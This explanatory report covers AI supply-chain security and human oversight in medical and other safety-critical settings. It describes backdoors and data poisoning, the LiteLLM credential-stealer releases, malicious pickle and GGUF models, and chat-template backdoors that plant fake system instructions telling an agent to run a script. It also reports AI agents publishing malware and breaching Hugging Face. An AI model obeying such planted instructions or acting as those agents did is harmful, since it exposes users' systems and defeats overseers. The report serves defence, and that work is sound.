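# Cybersecurity of AI supply chains and human oversight in safety-critical applications

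## What an AI supply chain is and what human oversight means

The supply chain of an AI system is everything the system contains or depends on that comes from somebody else: data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and services. Hospitals, power plants, factories and armed forces often buy AI systems from vendors, who build them from parts that universities, technology companies and volunteer programmers have published. An attacker who cannot break into a hospital may still be able to tamper with one of those parts before the hospital receives it.

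The stakes are highest in safety-critical applications, where a wrong output or a failure can injure or kill people or cause serious physical damage. Cybersecurity measures are supposed to keep bad components out, or at least reveal them. Human oversight is supposed to catch what gets through. A person monitors the system, judges its outputs, and can disregard, override, reverse or stop them.

### From collected data to the clinician's screen

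An invented example is a tool that reads CT scans of the head, marks places that look like fresh bleeding and gives each scan a probability score. Its parts all have real counterparts, and most medical AI is used in radiology. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,400 AI algorithms have regulatory approval in medicine, more than three-quarters of them for radiology.

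Such a tool can start from a base model, a general-purpose model that others adapt to particular tasks. Harsy and colleagues built one for radiology using 2.1 million three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET images from 125 institutional and public sources. About 61 per cent of the images came from academic medical centres, 34 per cent from research cohorts and 5 per cent from small public datasets. During training, the model filled in missing parts of scans, a method that needs no labels from doctors. This produced a file of weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. The group released the file for others to use. The supply chain therefore already includes the institutions that supplied the scans, the researchers who cleaned and combined them, and whichever website hosts the file.

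The vendor of the head-scan tool downloads a base model of this kind and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Here the examples are head scans, each labeled as bleeding or no bleeding. Partner hospitals provide the scans and a contractor provides the labels. Anyone who can alter a scan or a label at this point can alter what the model learns.

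Ordinary software surrounds the model, and programmers rarely write much of it from scratch. They install packages, which install further packages. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measures these dependencies in a reference set of 48 open-source projects that together cover an AI system from data collection to daily use. The projects list 4,664 direct dependencies. Including the packages that those need in turn, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A scan reader would use only part of that set, but its vendor still could not read all the code it depends on.

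The vendor then runs the finished model on rented computers in a cloud provider's data centre. The hospital's software sends each new scan there, and a score comes back to the radiologist's screen. Some hospitals instead run models on their own servers. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at six Canadian sites. The system checks the hospital's image archive, usually every 60 seconds, picks out the scans that each model can handle, runs the model and writes the result back into the archive, where clinicians open it in a viewer. Running models locally removes the cloud provider from the chain, but the hospital still depends on many other suppliers. The viewer and the image server come from open-source projects, and one of the platform's models, MedGemma 1.5, is an open medical model that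 drafts chest X-ray reports and is not yet ready for clinical use.

Assembling a system from so many parts can introduce errors even without an attacker. When Kadoury and colleagues audited the models on their own platform, they found missing model files and a description that named the wrong type of scan, and they kept the affected models away from clinicians. A hospital that buys a finished product usually knows less about its components than they did. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns that many US healthcare organisations have incomplete lists of their own vendors and little view of AI components that reach them through subcontractors, offshore developers or open-source projects. Joint guidance from eight countries, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), divides the chain into data, models,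 software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

### Why a model is harder to inspect than code

Cesarano and Monperrus explain why two checks that work on ordinary software don't work on a trained model. An engineer who distrusts ordinary software can read its source code, or compile the code again and compare the result with the supplier's copy. If the supplier has made the build reproducible, the two files should match exactly, and any difference points to tampering.

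Reading the weights fails because they contain no instructions, such as "mark this region as blood". The model's behaviour comes from a very large number of values acting together. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside models, have so far made partial progress. In late 2025, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a collection of interpretability work by the AI company Anthropic, stated that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had shifted from seeking complete understanding to pursuing narrower goals that it could test on current models.

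Rebuilding the model fails because training does not repeat exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on how the graphics processors happen to schedule their work. Over millions of training steps these differences grow, until two runs of the same procedure on the same machines yield different weights. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, can still confirm that the vendor received the file the research group published, but not how the group's machines produced it. If an attacker had got into those machines and altered the model, its hash would still be valid.

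That leaves testing, which means running the model on scans with known answers. Testing is good at finding frequent faults but much worse at finding a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. This is because the model performs normally without the trigger, and the tester does not know the trigger.

Faults also pass from one model to the next. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, or average the weights of several models into one. In each case, the new model depends on every model used to make it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical attacks on medical AI. In one, somebody tampers with a commercial medical base model at its vendor, and the fault reaches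 50 to 200 institutions at once. In another, an insider adds altered images to the training data of a hospital network's scan-reading tool (an attack known as data poisoning), and the tool starts to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. The misses look like familiar inequalities in care, so years pass before anyone finds the cause. The figures in both scenarios are estimates.

Such a delay is plausible because a model with a fault keeps running, whereas ordinary software often crashes or prints an error when a part does not fit. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 jobs on the platform of Kadoury and colleagues failed between 6 June and 22 July 2026, all because the study lacked the kind of images the model needed. The software caught these failures before the model ran. A job that returned a wrong measurement would have counted among the 515 that completed.

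### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists use three properties to describe what an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the data. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system without permission. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applied these properties to AI in a 2025 presentation, saying that an attacker may learn about the training data, cause incorrect output, or disrupt timely and reliable access to the model.

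If somebody steals head scans from the cloud provider, patients lose their privacy, which is a serious harm, but doctors still treat them correctly. If the cloud service goes down, the radiologists notice at once and read the scans without help, but more slowly, and the delay may seriously harm a patient with a bleed. If somebody alters the model so that it misses one kind of bleed, the tool still returns scores in the usual format, and a doctor sends a patient with that bleed home. Integrity matters most where people act on an output, because a wrong output of this sort looks like a right one and nobody switches to another method. This order varies by device. If an AI system controls a ventilator, an outage can kill as quickly as a wrong setting.

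Machinery engineers use a related term, functional safety. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it in the entry *functional safety* (2013) as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before the motor overheats provides functional safety. Thicker insulation also protects the motor, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input. Engineers can estimate how often such a sensor will fail from wear, but those estimates are little help against tampering, because an attacker can choose when the sensor fails and can disable the backup too.

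### Three positions for the human overseer

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when risks require it. They consider it effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, a clinician who happens to be in the room does not count. Somebody has to assign the role and train the person for it.

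Human oversight can be "in the loop" or "on the loop". In the loop, a person approves each output before it has any effect. For example, a radiologist must sign each head-scan report before it goes out. On the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, the tool might move suspected bleeds to the front of the queue while a duty radiologist monitors the list and can reorder it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approver to a gate and the watcher to a switch. A well-known scale of automation treats the two as neighbouring steps. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that the scale hides a difference in kind. If the radiologist falls asleep, no report leaves the department in the first case, but the tool keeps reordering the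 queue in the second.

A person can also be "over the loop" and review the system's record afterwards, such as every week or month. This review can change what the system does next, but it cannot undo a decision that has already taken effect. The distinction depends on whether the decision has taken effect, not on how much time has passed. Baum and Laux point out that someone can still stop an individual error if outputs are reviewed in a batch before any of them takes effect.

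| Position | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | Enough per case to form an opinion of one's own, also on busy days | The scan itself, the patient's history, the tool's score and its known limits | To reject an output without a penalty for slowing the queue |
| Watching, with power to intervene | A warning early enough to act before the output takes effect | A signal that separates a bad action from an unusual one | To stop or override the system on the spot |
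| Reviewing afterwards | Regular hours for the work, at short enough intervals to limit harm in between | A record of what the system did and of what turned out to be true | To suspend the tool, restrict its use or have it retrained |

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), each arrangement has a typical failure: approvers start rubber-stamping when the volume is high, monitors lose vigilance, and reviewers learn of harm to individuals late. Organisations therefore combine the arrangements. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist can override a single report, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many reports, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool and report the problem to the vendor.

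Formal authority to change an automated decision may have little effect in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites Poland's public employment service, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must be able to affect the outcome, know when and how to do so, be in a state to carry it out, and want to reduce the risk. The Polish case did not fully meet these conditions.

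Whether these conditions hold can change a tool's impact rating. Under the Health Sector Coordinating Council's scheme, decision support counts as medium impact when clinicians review all outputs and make the final decisions, while a diagnostic tool that works without a physician's review counts as critical. The same model can fall into either class, and a hospital that rates it medium impact has misclassified it if the review is a formality.

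### Automation bias and the tampered component

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two forms. People overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a bleed that the tool left unmarked. They also act on bad advice, as when a radiologist orders treatment for a bleed that the tool marked by mistake. Researchers have found the bias in medical diagnosis, among other settings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that it is the only psychological bias the European Union's AI Act names.

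The difficulty of overseeing automated systems is older than AI. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this "an impossible task". Checking requires a judgement at least partly independent of the system, as *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) also points out. A radiologist who looks at the mammogram herself has that independence. Baum and Laux contrast her with a surgeon whose judgement depends on a digital overlay that shows the structures beneath the tissue.

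Gaube and colleagues include spotting malicious manipulation among an overseer's tasks. They treat monitoring as signal detection, which requires that a cue exist and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. Accidental errors often leave cues, such as a blurred scan or a low confidence score. An attacker can aim for errors that leave none, so the overseer may not notice that someone has tampered with a component.

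The radiologist who signs reports sees one scan at a time, and a missing mark looks the same whether the brain is healthy or the model is compromised. A reviewer with months of records might see a pattern if someone has recorded which outputs were wrong. Such records can be incomplete. Over 13 weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 14.9 per cent of the models' reports, and Kadoury and colleagues caution that clinicians look at flagged and discordant cases more often than at the rest. Some tampering does not change the output, such as a software library that copies passwords to an attacker but leaves every score correct. Any warning would then have to come from the people who monitor the hospital's network.

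## Software: the compromised LiteLLM releases of 2026

In 2026 attackers twice added password-stealing code to LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects programs to AI models, while leaving its normal functions working. LiteLLM lets developers call more than 100 model services in a single format instead of writing separate code for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Many organisations also run it as a gateway, a server that passes on all their AI requests and tracks the costs. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* put LiteLLM's downloads in March at three million a day.

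A gateway needs a key for every model service it calls, and LiteLLM's gateway stores these keys in one database. Park (2026) explains in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* that anyone who breaks into the gateway's server gets the keys to all the AI accounts behind it. The vendor of the head-scan tool might use such a gateway to send findings to a language model that drafts the report. The same server might also hold passwords for the cloud storage where the vendor keeps its scans and model weights.

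### From a leaked key to a published release

The October attack began with a mistake in May, according to the company's own investigation, published two days after the attack in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). On 27 May LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform on which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

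On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found an access token for GitHub, the website where LiteLLM keeps its source code. A token is a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password. This one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited what it could do, so the attacker controlled all the company's code. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed the two-step login, so it does not ask for a second proof of identity before sensitive changes. The attacker used this access to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who maintained the code.

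LiteLLM publishes new versions through an automated release pipeline that fetches the source code, builds installable packages, signs them and uploads them. The attacker first tried to make the pipeline fetch its code from a lookalike repository, but could not get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction that had blocked it, and made the change. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

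Version 1.107.0 appeared at 11:39 UTC on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. Seven minutes later it was also in two public stores of Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. LiteLLM learned of the problem shortly before 13:00. It had the PyPI release frozen by 13:23, but the last images stayed up until 14:20, partly because the company had to wake the people with access to the image store.

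Singh (2026) analyzed the package for the security company SafeDep in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft found the same in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. The malware collected browser passwords, keys to cloud accounts and remote servers, tokens for AI tools, and the model-service keys in the LiteLLM gateway's database. It also installed a backdoor that let the attacker run more code on the machine later.

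The attacker seems to have wanted free computing. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, somebody was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon cloud logins. The cloud security company Wiz said this fitted a known crime, in which thieves run AI services on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. But the same logins would have been just as useful to somebody who wanted to replace the weights of a medical model.

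The number of machines the malware infected is still unknown. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but Park notes that this count includes automatic copying by mirror sites and build systems. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, adds that the maintainers themselves supplied the figure for the exposure time, and that the detailed analysis came from a company that sells protection against such attacks. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

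### A valid signature and two approvals

A digital signature shows that a file was approved with a particular key and has not changed since. LiteLLM had been signing its Docker images since the spring, and on 21 October its pipeline signed the malicious ones too. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid, because the images came from LiteLLM's pipeline and nobody had altered them afterwards. The pipeline had fetched source code that had already been tampered with.

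Comparing the package with the public source code would have revealed more. When Singh did this, he found an added line that appeared in no public version. He also found that the package didn't match its tag, the label that marks which source code a version comes from. But rejecting every package that differed from its source would also have blocked LiteLLM's legitimate releases. Singh found edits in five files, and four contained only a harmless change that the legitimate releases also contained. The comparison works as an automatic check only if a project's ordinary releases match their source exactly.

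LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. In November it stopped using a stored key and began tying each signature to the pipeline's identity. That leaves no long-lived key to steal, but it would not have stopped the October attacker, who had the pipeline do the signing.

The approval step had a similar weakness. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release and a special account, which works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that it could publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release between them. Every release still formally needed an approver, but this safeguard depended on the two accounts being controlled by different people, and the attacker held both.

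Keeping the office device would probably not have protected the release. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the approval rule altogether. An approval rule therefore protects releases only if the accounts that can change it are also secure. Jensen and Wang believe the attacker used separate tokens to leave fewer suspicious log entries.

### The March compromise and an older case

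LiteLLM had already rebuilt its pipeline once that year, after an attack in March.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Way in | A compromised security scanner | A leaked master key that nobody cancelled |
| Route to PyPI | Direct upload, bypassing the official pipeline | The official pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes by LiteLLM's account; at least two hours by Sonatype's | About an hour and three-quarters |
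| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Affected |

The scanner was Trivy, which LiteLLM ran to check its own software for security problems. Attackers had tampered with Trivy and used it to steal LiteLLM's token for uploading packages. The two accounts of the exposure time are hard to reconcile, but CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* reports that PyPI blocked both versions at about 11:25 UTC. That is 46 minutes after the upload time LiteLLM (2026) gave, which is close to the company's figure for the exposure time.

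Developers found the March malware because it had a bug. According to Trend Micro (2026), it started copies of itself endlessly, which crashed the machines it ran on. The attackers also tried to delay the response. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how they used a compromised GitHub account to close the public warning about the malware. Researchers later linked the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two alleged members. Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

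The possible scale of the March attack became public only in August, when Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations. G DATA (2026) warned that thieves may wait before using what they have stolen. The lack of confirmed victims five days after the October release is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

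Dholakia and Jaffer, who run LiteLLM, told users in April that the new pipeline was designed partly to reduce the risk of release tampering. The company moved releases to a separate repository, signed its images and replaced the stored upload token with credentials that expire quickly. These changes made it much harder to repeat the direct upload of March, but did little to stop someone with the owner's token from rewriting the pipeline's instructions.

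An attack in December 2022 needed no stolen credentials. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, published a nightly test version that depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted in its own index. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the standard installation tool gave PyPI's copy priority. People who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious copy, which sent the attacker files from their machines, including keys to remote servers. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. The maintainers renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

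### Dependencies and agent skills

The makers of an AI system depend not only on the packages inside it but also on the tools they use to build and check their software, such as Trivy, which may never appear in the finished product. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used a classifier to find 312,868 security discussions among developers on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and analysed a sample of 753 in detail. Many of the problems came from complex dependencies or from AI components that developers could not inspect. The sample contains only problems that somebody noticed, so it probably understates deliberate tampering.

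Using fewer packages reduces this risk. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of them the official library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing the library.

AI agents have created another kind of dependency, the skill. A skill is an add-on that enables an agent to do a task, such as filling in a particular form. It usually consists of written instructions, sometimes with small programs attached. Users download skills from public marketplaces, much as programmers download packages. A malicious skill can contain harmful code, but it can also contain instructions in plain English to read a password file and send it somewhere. A scanner that looks for malicious code may miss these instructions.

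In February 2026 the security company Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had checked on ClawHub, a marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, were malicious. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of them. That figure includes carelessly designed skills as well as malicious ones, so it is not directly comparable with Koi Security's. The damage a skill can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. LiteLLM's internal platform gave its agents the GitHub owner's token, so a malicious skill there could have taken the token even if no key had leaked.

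### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to pin versions by naming the exact version of each package to install, ideally with its hash, instead of accepting the newest. According to the company notice reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, the official Docker image was unaffected in March because LiteLLM had pinned its dependencies. In October, the people at risk had either installed LiteLLM from PyPI without pinning a version or run the new Docker image or one with a moving label such as "latest". Pinning also keeps old flaws in place, so somebody must still decide when to update.

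An organisation can make that decision safer by waiting, for example a week, before it installs anything new. A week's wait would have avoided all three malicious LiteLLM versions, which were gone within hours. Removal within hours can still be too late for those who install at once. G DATA recalls that an Anthropic model, attacking companies on its own, placed a malicious package on PyPI that infected 15 systems in less than an hour. But waiting works only if someone else examines the package in the meantime. The security company Upwind raised the alarm in October, but the March compromise was noticed only when machines crashed.

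Waiting also delays repairs. LiteLLM had planned to disclose vulnerabilities on 27 October, six days after the attack, and a customer who waited a week to install the public fix would have been exposed during that week to a flaw that attackers could read about. LiteLLM has since begun sending fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry first, because a public patch can give attackers "an immediate blueprint". A waiting period therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes, and someone has to check that each fix is genuine, since an attacker can label a malicious release a security fix.

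Short-lived credentials limit how long a leak is dangerous. LiteLLM's master key still worked more than four months after the company exposed it, but one that expired after an hour would have been useless by October. CryptoSlate reports that about 45,000 projects had adopted PyPI's system of short-lived publishing credentials by November 2025. Limiting a credential's permissions matters as much. The agents needed to propose changes to code, and a token that allowed only this could not have been used to switch off the restrictions on the release pipeline.

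The second person should approve releases with a credential that an attacker cannot copy from a server, such as a key locked inside a physical device. That person also needs to see where the pipeline is fetching its code from, because a request to release version 1.107.0 looks routine if it shows only the version number. Changes to the approval rules should need the same two people, even when the account owner makes them.

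The last defence is to limit what malware can reach if the other defences fail. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the malicious version on an internet-connected computer to change every password and key that the computer could reach. In a hospital, how many that includes depends on how engineers have laid out the network. If the AI gateway has no connection to the ventilators and infusion pumps, and stores no passwords for them, the malware cannot get to them from there. A firewall that allows the gateway to contact only approved addresses would also have made theft harder in October, when the malware sent what it found to a lookalike of LiteLLM's web address registered eight days earlier.

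Separation gives limited protection where the equipment needs the AI system's output. The head-scan tool has to send its scores to the hospital's image archive, so a firewall must let them through without checking whether they are correct.

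## Model files: malware in models shared on Hugging Face

Some model files can run a program as soon as somebody opens them, and others carry hidden instructions that take effect once the model is in use. People expect a package such as LiteLLM to contain code, but they may not expect it in a model, which looks more like data. Hugging Face is the largest source of models, and anyone can publish one there. In November 2026 it had about 3.27 million public model repositories, which are folders that each hold one model's files.

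The vendor of the head-scan tool could find several kinds of content in such a folder.

| Part | Purpose | How an attacker can misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that turn an input into an output | Some formats can hold instructions that run when the file opens |
| Configuration | Settings the loading software needs, such as the type of model | It can direct the software to a program in the same folder |
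| Tokenizer | Splits text into the short pieces a language model reads | It can come with its own program |
| Chat template | Arranges a conversation in the form the model expects | It can add instructions that the user never sees |
| Program code | Builds models that the standard software does not support | It runs with the permissions of whoever loads the model |

A model that reads scans has no use for a chat template. The language model that drafts the radiology report does need one.

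### Pickle files and weights-only formats

Opening a weights file can run a program if the file uses pickle, Python's general-purpose way of saving data and PyTorch's default format for weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and the computer carries them out in order. One instruction can fetch a function from a Python package on the machine, and another can run it. This lets programmers save almost any kind of object, but an attacker can add a few instructions that start a program. The model then loads as usual, and the user may notice nothing.

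Hugging Face developed a replacement for pickle called safetensors, which stores only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Opening a safetensors file copies the numbers into memory without carrying out any instructions from the file. PyTorch kept pickle, but since version 2.6 its loader has by default accepted only instructions classed as necessary for rebuilding weights. This is weaker protection because the loader still has to distinguish safe instructions from harmful ones. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) showed in *ShadowPickle* that malicious pickle files can evade both this loader and the leading scanners.

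A safe weights file does little to protect a user if the same folder contains a program that the loading software runs. Hugging Face's software is supposed to run such programs only if the user has turned on a setting that allows it. In July 2026, however, Mascellino reported in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that three flaws in the company's Diffusers library let a malicious repository run its code even when that setting was off.

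### The scan of November 2026

The security researcher Düzgün reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November found five malicious models. All five were in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. According to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026), 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files.

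A GGUF file contains a model's weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template. As Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, large developers usually release full-size weights, and other users convert them into the compressed GGUF files that most people run. So even someone who trusts the developer may be downloading a stranger's version of the model.

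ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün's tool also checks for data after the end of the weights, a part of the file that the programs that run GGUF models never read.

An account called Mir2k published two of the malicious models, which had 1,946 downloads between them. Each had a Windows program attached after the weights. The program could steal passwords, record what the user typed, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. The chat template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it extracted and started the program. Mir2k uploaded the files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November, and added the harmful instruction on 26 November.

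The other three models came from an account called timdedid and had 482 downloads. They contained no hidden program. If a user's message included a certain common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction that told an AI agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

GGUF seemed safe because it stores weights as plain numbers. JFrog, a software security company, knows of only one public case in which loading a GGUF file could run malicious code, and that required an old version of one library. The template is a small program, but the main GGUF software runs it in a restricted environment where it can do little except produce text. These attackers needed only text, because the model treats the template's additions as instructions from whoever set up the system. A person or an agent with permission to run commands then completes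 the attack. Safetensors would have blocked Mir2k's attached program, because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end. It would not have stopped the timdedid attack, since safetensors models come with the same kind of template in a separate file.

Düzgün's title gives the number of victims as more than 2,400, although the article notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The count doesn't measure infections either. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that loading one of Mir2k's models infects nobody, and that copies from before 26 November contain the program but not the instruction that leads to it. Nobody knows how many users ran the command. Download counts can also be fake. In May, according to Claw Times, the security company HiddenLayer suspected that someone had inflated the count of 244,000 downloads for a repository posing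 as OpenAI's.

The scan found five malicious models among 3.27 million, but it could count only those it was able to recognise. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners had raised no alert about any of the five. Düzgün demonstrated two further hiding places in GGUF files in the lab. A backdoor learned from training data would leave the template and file structure looking normal. The scan also covered only what was online that day.

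All five models posed as "uncensored" versions, modified to refuse fewer requests. The site hosted more than 6,500 uncensored models in July, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A medical vendor has little reason to choose one, but the same trick would work in any converted model. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but that day KIberblick still found a copy of one, with 173 downloads, on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

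### Wrong answers from unchanged weights

The attackers in November wanted control of computers, but a changed template can also corrupt a model's answers, which could be worse in a hospital. Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models and four programs for running them. They added hidden instructions to the templates and left the weights unchanged. The models performed normally unless a chosen phrase appeared, which activated the instructions and cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90 per cent to 15 per cent. Hugging Face's automated scans passed the altered files.

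The experiment did not include radiology reports, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But the attack relies on a model's ability to follow instructions, which developers work hard to improve. Pillar Security, where two of the researchers work, points out that anyone who reads a template can find the added logic. Few people do, and the change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may run to hundreds.

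Many products run a model with a wrapper, a script that prepares each prompt and edits the answer before the user sees it. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered the wrapper and a settings file so that the wrapper added text to the answers only if both files contained matching values. It would have been hard to see what the two files did together by checking either one alone.

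The researchers tested 15 models, using harmless added text such as a visible banner. In the five deployments they examined most closely, the added text got through in 91 to 100 per cent of cases. When they tried four existing defences one at a time, it still got through in 68 to 82 per cent. Scores on six of seven standard tests changed by less than two percentage points, because the scoring software picked out the answer and ignored the rest. A vendor that checks only accuracy could therefore miss this kind of tampering.

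The high success rate before defences is unsurprising, since a wrapper is ordinary code that does what its author programmed. The attack also needs a secret key on the machine that runs the model, and someone who only publishes files would not normally control that machine. The results for the four defences are more useful. One defence was a digital signature that covered the model but not the wrapper or settings. Signing those as well would block the attack, provided users check for the original developer's signature.

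### An AI agent that published malware

Two days before Düzgün's scan, JFrog found an AI agent publishing malicious models on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the case. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, took a program for stealing passwords and keys and uploaded it inside a fake version of a well-known Llama model. Fourteen seconds later the program ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test, and published the agent's keys and task list. JFrog learned from this leak that an AI agent had made the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

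Five hours later the same account published another model. It contained no weights, only code and the files needed to load it. Hugging Face showed no warning, and without a pickle file, pickle scanners had nothing to check. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. These repositories were gone before Düzgün's scan, so they are not among the five it found.

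The agent was careless but fast. Nine of the 13 repositories tested how one piece of loading software handled malformed files. An attacker who can produce variations this quickly can keep uploading them until one triggers no warning.

Hugging Face also has to protect itself from the files it hosts. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes a separate attack, disclosed in July, in which AI agents uploaded a malicious dataset and exploited flaws in the software Hugging Face used to process it. The attacker reached some of the company's internal databases and service credentials.

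### How flagged models spread

A warning on Hugging Face does not necessarily stop developers from using a model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026 for risks such as code that could run when the model is loaded. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names, then used Hugging Face's records to find later models and web applications based on them.

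The researchers found 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22.1 per cent, in the code of 5,040 GitHub repositories. Some of these repositories produced a total of 185 software packages. On Hugging Face, 1,239 web applications referred to flagged models. Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones. One flagged model, medalpaca-7b, was built for medical questions and has 32 fine-tuned variants.

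The researchers then looked at how 1,156 program files, excluding tests, used the models. In 553 of the 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model, the loading method left it open to the weakness behind the flag. In 261 places, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. None of the recurring code patterns included a check on where the model came from or whether anyone had altered it.

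These figures measure exposure and give little indication of how many attacks took place. A flag does not prove bad intent, since the flagged model that appeared most often was a test model made by Hugging Face itself. Finding a model's name in a public repository also doesn't show that anyone ran the code. The figures could also undercount exposure, because the search did not cover private code, where a hospital vendor would probably keep its own. Only 43 of the 419 fine-tuned models had a flag, but nobody had scanned most of the variants in the family the researchers examined most closely.

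### Scanning, safe formats, isolation and registries

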